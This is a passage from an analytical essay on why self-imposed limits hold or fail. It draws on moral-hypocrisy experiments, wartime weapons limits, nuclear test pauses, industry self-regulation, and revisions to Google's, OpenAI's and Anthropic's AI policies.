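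Sie doubts that the students did anything wrong. If two people kneel to help a stranger and see a lost bracelet at the same moment, tossing a coin for it seems fair. If one arrives first and sees it alone, few people think the first owes the second a coin toss. Batson's students were in an ambiguous position between these cases, and may have accepted the equal-chance principle only because the researchers presented it as the moral one. On this reading, they failed to follow a rule they should not have endorsed. Some companies may similarly adopt an absolute rule because it sounds right, then find it unreasonable in the first hard case. They would look hypocritical for breaking it, but their mistake was promising too much.

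Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno tested double standards in 2007. Their 76 participants could assign themselves a short, easy task or a long, tedious one, or use a randomising procedure to decide. About 88% skipped the procedure and took the easy task, according to Northeastern University (2007), where the two worked. These participants rated their own fairness at about 4 out of 7, while people who watched a stranger do the same rated the stranger at about 3 (Jones, 2011). Participants were just as lenient towards a stranger who supposedly shared a trivial trait with them. In a follow-up, Northeastern University reports, the two psychologists concluded that people recognise their own unfairness as readily as other people's, and judge themselves leniently because they then rationalise it.

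The finding about groups has not held up well. Robertson, Akles and Van Bavel (2024), in *Preregistered Replication and Extension of "Moral Hypocrisy"*, repeated the experiment online with 610 Americans, using a method and analysis fixed in advance. They sorted people into "overestimators" and "underestimators" after a dot-counting task. Participants who had not volunteered for the harder task generally judged members of the other group to be as fair as themselves and their own group. Only those who identified strongly with their new group favoured it. The bias did appear among 606 Democrats and Republicans, who rated the same choice as less fair when a political opponent made it. The Association for Psychological Science's *Making Sense of Moral Hypocrisy* quotes the researchers' explanation that groups disparage each other when they compete for something only one of them can have.

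The second experiment is more relevant to rival states. It suggests that Americans and Chinese would judge each other's military AI more harshly than their own because the two countries are rivals, not because people excuse any group they happen to belong to. But the experiment involved a choice between two tedious tasks, which is very different from a choice about weapons.

### What audiences punish

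There would be little reason to expect actors to avoid double standards if they had nothing to lose by them. Jordan, Sommers and colleagues (2017) argue in *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* that people dislike hypocrites because their condemnation of an act falsely signals that they don't commit it. In their experiments, condemning an act was more convincing than simply claiming to behave well. In one study, participants thought worse of a hypocrite who downloaded music illegally after condemning the practice than of a liar who did so after denying it outright.

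The Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us* reports that participants were much kinder to hypocrites who admitted that they sometimes did what they condemned. Participants thought these "honest hypocrites" no worse than people who did the same thing and kept quiet. A company that announces an exception should therefore suffer less than one caught hiding it.

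However, *When Hypocrisy is Rewarded* (2021) found that people favour someone who says lying is never acceptable, even if that person lies, over someone who says it is sometimes acceptable and behaves accordingly. According to a summary by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, admitting moral nuance hurts a speaker more than hypocrisy does. These results and the earlier ones are compatible if audiences forgive a lapse from a strict rule more easily than a looser rule. In that case, developers have a reason to overpromise, because "We will never build weapons" would earn more goodwill than "We will build weapons under these five conditions", even if they expect to behave identically under either.

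Experiments on how people judge political leaders more closely resemble the case of a broken public commitment. In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, Tomz (2007) asked Americans about a president who threatens to use force against an invading country and then does nothing. Approval of the president fell across a wide range of conditions, and fell further the more the president had escalated. Of those who disapproved, 72% said their reason was the inconsistency between the president's words and actions.

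A self-imposed limit is a promise not to act. In *Backing Out or Backing In?*, Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015) compared breaking such a promise with failing to carry out a threat. They told 2,226 Americans, in six groups of about 370, that one country had invaded another. Some groups heard that the president threatened to intervene, and others that the president promised to stay out. The president then either followed through or reversed course, sometimes citing new information. The president lost support for breaking the promise to stay out, but less than for failing to carry out the threat. Citing new information reduced the loss in both cases, but by less when the president had promised to stay out.

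This is the best experimental evidence that the public punishes an actor for dropping a limit. It also implies that an actor that drops a limit has a motive to cite new information, whether or not it has any. But the experiment measured opinions of an imaginary president shortly after people read a few sentences, so it can't show that voters would remember the reversal at an election or that corporate customers would move their business.

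Levy and colleagues open with a real case in which the wording mattered. In April 1861, Abraham Lincoln wrote that he had no purpose to invade Virginia "as I understand the word *invasion*", but by the end of June he was planning an offensive there. Lincoln's public had to decide whether he had broken a promise, whereas survey respondents are told plainly that the president broke one.

Michael Horowitz's *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016) reports two survey experiments on autonomous weapons. Americans became more supportive of developing the weapons if other countries or armed groups were doing so, and much more willing to use them if that would protect US troops. This need not be a double standard, since someone could consistently hold that any country may build such weapons once its rivals have them. To find out, a researcher would have to ask the same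 people whether China may build them in response to American ones. The results do suggest that public opposition does little to sustain a limit when countries compete, because each side's programme makes the other's more popular.

### From individuals to firms and states

A company's executives have a self-image to protect, but the company itself does not. A company can also have a double standard without any individual being a hypocrite, which an experiment on one person can't reproduce. For example, the policy team may write a ban it believes in while the sales team negotiates a contract it considers harmless, and nobody compares the two.

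Rationalisation probably carries over better from experiments to organisations, because organisations employ people to do it. Lawyers and press officers have weeks to find a reason why their organisation's case is different, while a student in an experiment has a few minutes. In work described by the Association for Psychological Science, Effron, Epstude and Roese show that people excuse conduct by imagining what would have happened otherwise. A company might argue, for example, that if it had refused a contract, a less careful company would have taken it. Such arguments are especially hard to refute because nobody can observe what would have happened. The company's argument may be true, but its competitors can say the same.

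An internal review that leadership can override resembles the coin in Batson's experiments, because it lets a company's leaders feel and look fair while getting the answer they wanted. The mirror studies suggest, by analogy only, that scrutiny helps most when a precise standard already exists, since otherwise the actor may adjust the standard. Unlike the students, firms and states keep records, face organised critics and decide about stakes far larger than a raffle ticket. Some of these differences restrain them, but larger stakes also bring larger temptations. When Batson's team added electric shocks for poor performance, the share of students using the coin fell to 30% and every student took the better task.

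### A test for double standards

Accusations of hypocrisy often depend on whether two acts are really the same. Rai and Holyoak (2011), in *The Rational Hypocrite*, found that the less an action resembled the conduct covered by an earlier standard, the less hypocritical people rated it. They argue that some apparent hypocrisy comes from differing judgements of that resemblance rather than dishonesty. The accuser and the accused can therefore both be sincere.

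One test for a double standard is to describe an act without naming the actor, including every condition that supposedly justifies it, and ask whether the actor would accept the same act from a rival who met those conditions. For example, a government might say that its autonomous weapons are acceptable because senior officials review each design. The description would be "a state fields weapons that choose their own targets, after senior officials have reviewed the design." If the government would still object when a rival's review was equally strict, the review doesn't explain why it accepts its own weapons but not the rival's, and it has a double standard. If it objects only because it doubts that the rival's review is genuine, the disagreement is about a fact, which inspectors might be able to settle.

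A rival must be able to meet the conditions. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a state keep nuclear weapons if it exploded one before 1 January 1967. This names no country, but exactly five states meet the condition and no other state ever can. *Dilemmas of Global Governance* uses the non-proliferation regime as an example of organisational hypocrisy. Defenders can reply that having fewer nuclear states makes everyone safer, including those without the weapons. That is a serious argument for accepting the treaty's unequal treatment of states, but the treatment is still unequal.

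Many exemptions have a better defence. Hardly anyone calls it a double standard that a police officer may lock up a suspect but a citizen may not lock up a neighbour, because the officer has lawful authority and must answer to a court. A country that shoots back at an invader also does something physically similar to what the invader does, but in self-defence. A developer that forbids surveillance to private customers but permits some of it to an intelligence agency can appeal to the same differences. They matter morally, and any government could in principle meet the conditions they set.

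The actor usually judges for itself whether it meets the condition. Every government writes its own laws, so a rival that legalises mass surveillance has "lawful authority" too, and nearly every party to a war claims self-defence. If the developer requires approval by an independent judge, it has to accept the same surveillance by any foreign state with independent judges. It also has to check that its own customer actually gets that approval, which may be impossible in classified work. The defence is then sound in principle, but outsiders cannot tell whether it justifies this particular exemption.

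An actor can also claim insincerely that it would accept the rule for a rival. How it reacted when a rival actually did the same thing is better evidence. For example, the United States condemned unrestricted submarine warfare in 1917 but ordered it in 1941. Even if the claim is sincere, it shows only that the actor is consistent. A government that would let every country field autonomous weapons without any human control has no double standard, but its rule may still be terrible.

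## The record before AI in weapons pledges and industry codes

States restricted their own weapons long before any company wrote a usage policy, and archives, trials and defectors have since exposed much of what those states did in secret. Several of these limits were treaty obligations, so they were not strictly self-imposed. They are still useful evidence, because a government that breaks a legally binding rule will probably not treat a voluntary one more carefully.

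### Submarines and merchant ships

In the 1930s the major naval powers agreed that a submarine attacking a merchant ship had to follow the same rules as a surface warship. Unless the ship persistently refused to stop or resisted a search, the submarine had to take the ship's passengers, crew and papers to a place of safety before sinking it. Nuremberg.media's *Court Presented With Order Banning U Boats to Save Sunken Ship Crews* (2021) reproduces the text of these rules. They came from the London Naval Treaty of 1930, which the United States and Japan signed, and the London Protocol of 1936 reaffirmed them. Germany acceded to the protocol, according to the Nuremberg judgment reproduced by PHDN, a French history website.

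A submarine that obeyed these rules gave up most of its advantages. It had to surface, where even a lightly armed merchant ship could sink it, and it had no room for the people it was supposed to save. According to a book review from the Naval Submarine League, Hyman Rickover, then a US Navy lieutenant, argued in 1935 that navies would have to abandon the rules whatever the treaties required.

Survivors and neutral governments reported the sinkings, so breaches could be detected without inspectors. But once two countries are at war, the victim has few penalties left to threaten. Germany gradually loosened its orders from autumn 1939, and its submarines were soon sinking even neutral ships without warning inside declared zones.

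The United States abandoned the rules within hours of entering the war. At 5:52 p.m. in Washington on 7 December 1941, the day of the attack on Pearl Harbor, Admiral Harold Stark ordered unrestricted air and submarine warfare against Japan. According to HistoryNet's review of Joel Holwitt's book *Execute Against Japan*, the order reversed a principle that American governments had defended since the country's founding. Navy officers had been planning the campaign while lawyers and the Naval War College still argued over draft instructions for the conduct of war, according to the Naval Submarine League's review. Pearl Harbor therefore removed the political obstacle to an existing plan. American submarines went on to sink more than half of the merchant tonnage that Japan lost.

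At Nuremberg, the Allies prosecuted Admiral Karl Dönitz, who had commanded Germany's submarines, for breaking the same rules. According to the Robert H. Jackson Center, his lawyer, Otto Kranzbühler, got permission to send written questions to Admiral Chester Nimitz, the American commander in the Pacific, and offered the answers in evidence on 2 July 1946. Nimitz confirmed that the United States had waged unrestricted submarine warfare in the Pacific from its first day in the war.

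The judges still found that Dönitz had violated the protocol by having neutral ships sunk in the zones and by forbidding rescues. They accepted that aircraft might have made rescue impossible, but reasoned that a commander who could not carry out a rescue had to let the merchant ship pass. However, they did not base any of Dönitz's sentence on these breaches, because of Nimitz's answers and a British order of May 1940 to sink all vessels at night in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway.

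Citizendium's *Karl Doenitz* treats the Dönitz judgment as the only time the Nuremberg tribunal accepted a "you too" defence. But Kranzbühler, Dönitz's lawyer, had argued that the Americans acted lawfully and that the question was how to interpret the 1930 agreement. On that argument, both sides had reinterpreted the rule rather than broken it. The judges rejected this and kept the rule but waived the penalty, so future commanders knew they would face little punishment for breaking it if the enemy did the same.

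### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons for the United States without waiting for any other country to do the same. *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), available from the State Department's Office of the Historian, renounces lethal and incapacitating biological warfare and confines the programme to defensive research. It permits work on offensive aspects where this is "necessary to determine what defensive measures are required", which makes it hard to tell whether a laboratory's work is really defensive.

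In the same memorandum, the government renounced the first use of incapacitating chemical weapons but exempted riot-control agents and herbicides, which American forces were using in Vietnam at the time. It also ordered officials to draft a statement that the Geneva Protocol, the 1925 treaty against chemical and biological warfare, did not prohibit riot-control agents or herbicides.

By contrast, the United States gave up little military advantage when it renounced biological weapons. It already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and germs act slowly and can infect the side that releases them. Leitenberg (2014) reports in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that the United States destroyed its stockpiles in 1971 and 1972 and converted the facilities. In 1975, a Senate committee learned that a Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) official had violated Nixon's order to destroy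 such stocks by keeping about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, an amount too small for any foreign government to have found.

The renunciation helped produce the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. Britain's draft would have banned research and allowed on-site verification, but the American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions. At the end of 1971, as the negotiations neared their end, the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its own programme. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, including at least seven or eight that could together have started making thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order. New techniques in molecular genetics made the work more attractive, though the delivery systems could not reach the continental United States apart from Alaska.

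Outsiders missed most of this for nearly two decades. An anthrax outbreak killed more than sixty people in Sverdlovsk in 1979, and the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The decisive evidence came in October 1989, when the director of a major laboratory defected to Britain. American and British leaders and officials then pressed Moscow to close the programme as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed, although Politburo documents prove he knew about it.

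Boris Yeltsin admitted the Soviet biological weapons programme in 1992 and promised to abolish it, but left the officials who had run it in their jobs. Russia then agreed to open its military biological facilities to visits, but let the negotiations over those visits collapse between 1993 and 1996. Three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Milton Leitenberg testified to Congress in 2014, so exposing the programme had not been enough to confirm that the breach of the Biological Weapons Convention was over.

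The United States may also have weakened the example it set. American agencies had been feeding Soviet intelligence false information about chemical and biological weapons since 1965, and after Nixon's announcement a double agent told the Soviets that the American biological programme was secretly continuing. Officials ended the deception in 1971. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary of a book by Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, suggests that it may have reinforced a Soviet belief in a hidden American programme. Leitenberg interviewed Soviet officials and scientists and concludes in his testimony that the campaign did not affect the decision to violate the convention. He is probably right, since the Central Committee documents never mention it. Soviet intelligence never found a secret American facility either, but that did not lead Moscow to stop its own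 programme.

### Two pauses in nuclear testing

The first long pause in nuclear testing began in the autumn of 1958, when the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped exploding bombs while they negotiated a ban in Geneva. No treaty required them to stop. Each gave up the chance to test new designs and had to worry that the others were preparing to resume, since monitors could easily detect a large explosion in the atmosphere but not plans for one.

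President Eisenhower announced in December 1959 that the United States considered itself free to test nuclear weapons again, though it would give notice first. The Soviet government had promised not to resume testing unless the Western powers did. France, which had never joined the pause, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. At the end of August 1961 the Soviet government announced that it would resume, and it began the next day. It carried out more than fifty tests that autumn, including the largest explosion ever made. The United States resumed with an underground test two weeks after the first Soviet one.

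Whether the Soviet test series broke Moscow's promise depends on whether the French tests had already released Moscow from it. Either way, the Soviet Union had gained a head start by the time the limit visibly failed. A series that large takes months to prepare, so Soviet engineers must have been at work while Soviet diplomats were still negotiating.

In 1960 and 1961, during the pause in testing, American scientists at the Los Alamos laboratory also secretly ran a series of experiments in which the nuclear reaction released less energy than a pound of TNT. The Eisenhower administration decided that these were not weapons tests and so were allowed.

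The same question of what counts as a test now threatens the second pause. The Soviet Union declared a moratorium in 1991 and China stopped testing in 1996, according to Responsible Statecraft. The last American test, "Divider", took place in September 1992, according to the Hoover Institution. The United States and China signed the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty but never ratified it, and it has not entered into force, so the pause rests largely on national promises. Russia withdrew its ratification in November 2023 but promised not to test as long as the United States did not, according to Panamericana's *Rusia lanza advertencia sobre el reinicio de pruebas nucleares*. Only North Korea has exploded a nuclear device this century, most recently in 2017, according to Kyiv Post's *‘We Are Only Country Doesn’t Test’*.

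In October 2025 President Trump instructed the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" because of other countries' programmes, in a post quoted by Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 29 No. 41*. Christopher Yeaw, a State Department official, said in February 2026 that this meant matching alleged low-yield tests by Russia and China, not returning to huge atmospheric explosions. Both countries deny such tests. *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests* (Tandon, 2026) reports Yeaw's main evidence, a magnitude 2.75 event on 22 June 2020 that he attributed to a Chinese explosion muffled by a large underground cavity.

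That accusation is very hard to settle. US officials put the alleged explosion at about 10 tons of TNT, and the Arms Control Association's *Two Nuclear Wrongs Don't Make a Right* argues that the seismic data don't conclusively show a test. The organisation that monitors the test ban detected nothing resembling one, but its head acknowledged that its network can only detect explosions of about 500 tonnes or more. Yeaw called the treaty a fig leaf for that reason. His criticism of the monitoring is fair, but the same gap prevents him from proving his charge. A state that wants to end its restraint can accuse a rival of an undetectable breach, and the rival can't refute the accusation even if it is false.

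Who would gain from renewed testing is also disputed. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms-control official, told senators in March 2026 that alleged foreign tests put the United States at an "intolerable" disadvantage, according to Reuters' *State Dept* (2026). But the United States has carried out more than a thousand tests and China 45, so China would probably learn more if testing openly resumed. Data may not be the only motive for testing. Deep Cuts' *Preserving the Test Moratorium* (2026) mentions reports from 2020 that American officials were considering a test as leverage in arms-control negotiations.

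DiNanno also told the senators that the government had not decided what any testing programme would look like. On 30 September 2026 the NNSA (2026), the agency that maintains American nuclear warheads, set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve the detection of low-yield nuclear tests. Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar* reports that the charge sat about 300 metres down, in a cavity that simulated how a secret test would be muffled. It also reports that Washington has still not said clearly whether explosive nuclear tests will resume. AFP's *Russia says new US nuclear tests could spur dangerous 'domino effect'* (2026) reports Russia's warning that an American test would set off a "domino effect". The pause has lasted three decades longer than the first one, but each major power now says its own restraint depends on the others'.

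### Satellites and landmines

In April 2022 the United States promised not to destroy satellites in tests of missiles launched from the Earth. Five months earlier Russia had destroyed one of its own satellites and scattered more than 1,500 trackable pieces of debris through low orbit. The pledge bound only the United States, but other governments soon made similar promises. In December 2022 the United Nations General Assembly voted 155 to 9 to call on all states to do the same, with Russia and China voting against.

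Anyone with a capable radar can detect a breach of the US pledge not to carry out destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles, because the debris stays in orbit. Breaking the pledge would also gain the United States little. American forces had shown in 2008 that they could hit a satellite with a missile, and they have more satellites to lose to debris than anyone else. The pledge does not cover owning such missiles, using them in war, testing them against an empty point in space, or attacking satellites by other means. The United States carried out no destructive test in the three years after the announcement, but the promise was easy to keep by the standard Downs and colleagues apply to treaties.

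The United States has changed its self-imposed limits on anti-personnel mines under almost every president since the 1997 Ottawa Convention, which bans them completely. It never joined the convention, mainly because it wanted to keep the mines for the defence of South Korea.

| Year | Administration | Policy on anti-personnel mines |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Clinton | End use outside Korea by 2003, and join the convention by 2006 if alternatives are ready |
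| 2004 | Bush | Drop the aim of joining; allow mines that destroy or deactivate themselves anywhere, and give up the others after 2010 |
| 2014 | Obama | No use outside the Korean peninsula |
| 2020 | Trump | Commanders may again use self-destructing mines anywhere |
| 2022 | Biden | Return to the 2014 limits |
| 2024 | Biden | Supply mines to Ukraine |
| 2025 | Trump | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth orders the 2022 policy reversed |

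American forces rarely used anti-personnel mines even when policy allowed them. Their last known use was in the Gulf War of 1991, apart from a single munition in Afghanistan in 2002. The policy was reversed repeatedly, yet American forces used almost no mines for three decades, so the restraint can't be credited to the policies. They were mostly fighting wars of movement or counter-insurgency far from home, where mines endanger their own troops and cause a political scandal.

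The 2022 US landmine policy was tested hardest in Ukraine, whose army needed the mines. The policy also barred the United States from helping others do what the Ottawa Convention prohibits, and Ukraine is a party to the convention. In November 2024, with Russian troops advancing, the Biden administration approved sending the mines anyway, stressing that they would become inert within weeks. It kept the general rule but made an exemption for the first urgent case. A binding treaty has not fully protected the ban either. In 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all gave notice that they would leave the convention, citing the threat from Russia. They used its withdrawal procedure, so they changed their commitments openly and did not breach the treaty.

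### Studies that compare many limits

A handful of anecdotes can't show whether militaries keep to limits mainly because of clear rules, fear of retaliation or something inside the armed forces. Jeffrey Legro addressed this question in *Which Norms Matter?* (1997) by comparing Second World War limits on submarine attacks against merchant ships, the bombing of civilians and the use of poison gas. He graded each rule on how specific it was, how long it had lasted and how widely states accepted it. He then examined each country's military culture, meaning the way of fighting that an armed service considered natural and had trained, equipped and promoted people for.

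The submarine limit collapsed even though it was precise and nearly every naval power had accepted it, while the limit on gas survived the war in Europe. Legro found that military culture predicted this pattern better than the strength of the rules did. The German navy expected its submarines to hunt merchant ships and soon escaped the restriction. The Royal Navy thought mainly in terms of battleships and kept its submarines under the rules for longer, even after German attacks had given it an excuse to abandon them. Britain's air force had built its identity around strategic bombing and pushed for escalation, whereas few officers in any army wanted to fight with gas.

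Fear of retaliation, the obvious rival explanation, can't fully explain the restraint on gas, because both sides also feared having their cities bombed and still bombed each other's. But Legro's sample is small and all from one war. A service's culture can also reflect a sensible judgement about what works. Gas drifts with the wind and slows the attacker, so officers may have disliked it for reasons any competent army would share.

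James Morrow's *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007) covers the wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991. For each pair of opponents, Morrow graded how far each side complied with the rules in areas such as prisoners of war, aerial bombing, civilians and chemical weapons, and recorded whether each had ratified the relevant treaty.

Each side's conduct generally tracked the other's, and did so more closely when both had ratified the treaty. Democracies complied better when they had ratified a treaty, but were not reliably more restrained than other states when they hadn't. Compliance was best on chemical and biological weapons and worst on the treatment of civilians. Morrow argues that this is because commanders control a chemical arsenal centrally, whereas any soldier with a rifle can kill a civilian or a prisoner, and the enemy can't tell whether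 such a killing was policy.

States choose which treaties to ratify, so some of the effect may come from governments that intended to comply anyway. Enemies' conduct can also be correlated because a war for national survival tends to make both sides brutal. Even so, Morrow's findings suggest that a one-sided promise has an important weakness, because neither side can easily treat the other's conduct as a violation that deserves a measured response.

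Legro and Morrow differ in emphasis, but their findings are compatible. Reciprocity can preserve a limit that the armed forces are willing to keep, but it is much less likely to do so when a service has built its plans around the forbidden act, as the German navy had with submarine attacks on merchant ships.

### Two industries that tried to police themselves

Companies, like armed services, have their own habits and plans, but they rarely face armed attack from rivals and usually operate under a regulator. The chemical industry adopted its best-known code, Responsible Care, after a gas leak at a Union Carbide subsidiary's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in December 1984. The American trade association launched the programme in 1988 and required its members to take part. Firms promised to follow codes on pollution, plant safety and openness with local communities. In its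 early years, the programme had no independent inspectors, and the association did not expel firms for poor performance.

Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). American law requires plants to report their releases of toxic chemicals, so they could do this without having to trust the association. Using data from 1987 to 1996, they weighted each plant's emissions by toxicity and compared them with the emissions expected from a plant of the same size in the same line of business.

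Firms that joined were dirtier than comparable firms that stayed out. After the programme began, members also improved more slowly than non-members, even though a dirty plant normally has cheaper improvements available than a clean one. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit penalties, because poor performers can join for the good name.

Such a comparison may miss other differences between members and non-members. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for these in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013) and still found that members' plants raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% relative to similar plants owned by non-members. But their companion study, *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), found that membership reduced accidents by about 69%. A plausible reason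 for the difference is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and makes the news, while routine emissions mostly harm people downwind. The code seems to have helped where members already had a strong reason to improve.

American nuclear operators set up a much stricter system of self-regulation. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year. Joseph Rees sums up their motive in the title of his history, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). Another accident at any plant could have shut down the whole industry, so every company had reason to care how the worst operator ran its plants.

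About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff from other companies. The team watches the operators at work, compares what it sees with detailed standards, and gives the plant a grade. INPO keeps the reports confidential but reveals the grades to the assembled chief executives, so they learn which of their peers is endangering them. The industry's mutual insurer also takes the grades into account, so a bad one can cost money.

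At Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, peer pressure worked only after the government had closed the plant. INPO criticised the plant's management for years without much effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, ordered a shutdown after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote a scathing letter to the owner's board, and the company's top executives soon left. Emergency reactor shutdowns across the industry fell sharply during the 1980s, but federal regulation tightened over the same period, and nobody can fully separate its effect from INPO's. INPO's inspections also failed to prevent a serious lapse at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel.

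INPO also had advantages that few industries share. Most of its members were regional monopolies when it was founded, so they could let each other's engineers study their plants without risking the loss of customers. AI developers compete directly, so each would have good reason to keep a rival's inspectors away from its models.

### Conditions that recur, and the choice of cases

Comparing the cases in pairs shows more about why limits hold than counting successes. Breaches were almost certain to be detected in submarine warfare and nearly impossible to detect with biological weapons, yet the United States abandoned the first limit and broadly kept the second. Its armed forces wanted submarines more because they could cut off an island economy's supplies, while germ weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal. The Soviet military valued germ weapons more highly and violated a treaty that prohibited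 them. Detection seems to matter most when an actor is tempted to breach a limit but penalties would deter it. The chemical companies and the nuclear operators both feared the consequences of another disaster, but only the operators combined inspections with penalties.

Soviet engineers in 1961 and American naval planners in 1941 both prepared to abandon their limits before they had, or had announced, a reason to. Evidence of preparation, such as equipment, training and contracts, may therefore predict whether a limit will fail better than its wording does. This evidence is imperfect, because a cautious government also prepares in case its rival cheats first.

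This record is drawn from famous cases, which are not a fair sample. Historians write more about promises broken in wartime, which leave evidence such as sunken ships and trials, than about limits nobody wanted to break. In 1995, for example, states agreed to a little-known ban on laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely. Adding many such untested limits would raise the apparent rate of compliance without showing whether states keep limits they have reason to break. The record also leaves out promises that governments considered and refused to make, presumably because they expected those promises to put them at a disadvantage.

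Knowledge of secret breaches also depends on luck. A list of successful limits compiled in 1978 would probably have included the Biological Weapons Convention. The Soviet breach became known because a scientist defected and the Soviet state then collapsed. Some limits that now count as kept may also have been broken in secret. The opposite error is unlikely, since archives will probably not reveal that a documented breach never took place.

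## How AI companies' written limits have changed

Successive versions of a company's policy show what it allowed itself to do on each date, but not what it did. A company may have done forbidden work before it deleted the ban, or may never do that work even after deleting it.

### Bans on military uses

Google wrote its ban after a dispute with its staff over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for which it developed AI to analyse drone footage. Thousands of employees signed a petition in April 2018 calling on the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the partnership, and dozens resigned the next month, as Kelleher reported in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Google confirmed that it would not renew the contract and days later announced its AI principles, which included the ban, according to CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons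 or Surveillance*. It gave up the contract because its staff objected, not because a rule required it.

The principles listed "AI applications we will not pursue": technologies likely to cause overall harm, surveillance that violates international norms, uses that contravene human rights, and weapons or other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly help someone injure them. The entry on overall harm let Google proceed if it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. The entry on weapons had no such exception, but the words "principal purpose" meant that a developer could argue that software for labelling vehicles in drone footage was allowed because it is mainly for recognising objects, even if an officer later uses the labels to choose a target. Pichai also said that Google would keep working with the military in areas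 such as cybersecurity and search and rescue, according to *Google rules out using artificial intelligence for weapons*, a news report from the time.

On 4 February 2025 Google removed the whole list. Two of its senior executives, Manyika and Hassabis (2025), explained in *Responsible AI* that AI had grown from a niche research topic into "a general-purpose technology". They also cited competition between countries for leadership in AI and argued that "democracies should lead in AI development". In place of the list, Google now promises human oversight, due diligence and projects whose likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks, so the balancing test that once applied to harm in general now applies to weapons too.

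Neither reason explains the deletion very well. A general-purpose model doesn't have injury as its principal purpose, so the old ban already allowed Google to build one. The argument about democracies supports an exemption for democratic governments, but Google dropped the ban for every customer. Google may have no intention of arming autocracies, and export laws would often stop it, but its principles no longer specifically rule out weapons for any customer. Google has kept the name "AI Principles" through these changes, so a reader has to check which edition the company means. PC Gamer's *The AI era is no longer a distant promise* reports that Google still called the principles its "north star standards" in 2026.

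OpenAI announced its change much less openly. Until 10 January 2024, its usage policies banned activity with a high risk of physical harm and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The new policies prohibited users from harming themselves or others, with "develop or use weapons" as an example, and no longer mentioned the military. The Intercept (2024), which first reported the deletion, noted that the old ban on military uses would seemingly have ruled out any official use by the Department of Defense.

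OpenAI wrote in its changelog that the update was meant "to be clearer and provide more service-specific guidance", according to Engadget's *OpenAI's policy no longer explicitly bans the use of its technology*. The Decoder's *OpenAI no longer explicitly excludes the use of its AI systems* reports that a company spokesperson would not comment when reporters asked whether the ban on harming others excluded military use in general. A clearer policy should have made that question easier to answer. Bai (2024), in *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs*, compared the two versions of the policy for an archive of companies' terms and described the new universal prohibitions as existing restrictions rephrased with added examples. That description is right about most of the list, but the new version omits the ban on military use.

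OpenAI then gave a better reason. It was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on cybersecurity tools for open-source software, and a spokesperson quoted by Verdict said it was unclear whether the old policy allowed such work. Few people who fear AI weapons would object to this project, but OpenAI could have permitted defensive cybersecurity and kept the rest of the ban. Its explanation also suggests, as comparing the two pages could not, that OpenAI changed the policy to fit what it was already doing. It had begun the project while its own page forbade military uses, so it had either breached the policy or read "military" narrowly.

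Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objected that the remaining language was vague and did not make clear how OpenAI would enforce it. AI Now Institute's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for Military and Warfare* adds that Microsoft, a major defence contractor, had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and resold its tools. OpenAI and Google revised their limits, whereas Meta made an exemption in November 2024 to open its Llama models to American defence agencies.

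### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Unlike usage policies, which restrict customers, frontier safety frameworks restrict the developer itself, so a strict one can cost it far more than a lost contract. Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. It defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the safety levels of biological laboratories, and placed Anthropic's models of the time at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without help.

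Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety measures fell behind. It would test for the next level of danger at least every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better training methods. It aimed to design the tests so that a model would fail while it still needed six times more effective compute to become truly dangerous. Because this margin was larger than the fourfold interval between tests, a model that had just passed one test should not have been able to become dangerous before the next. If a model failed a test and the safeguards were not ready, training had to stop. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

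In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a submission to the British government, Anthropic called the commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy. The company put it a little more softly in its public announcement, writing that the system "implicitly requires" temporary pauses in training.

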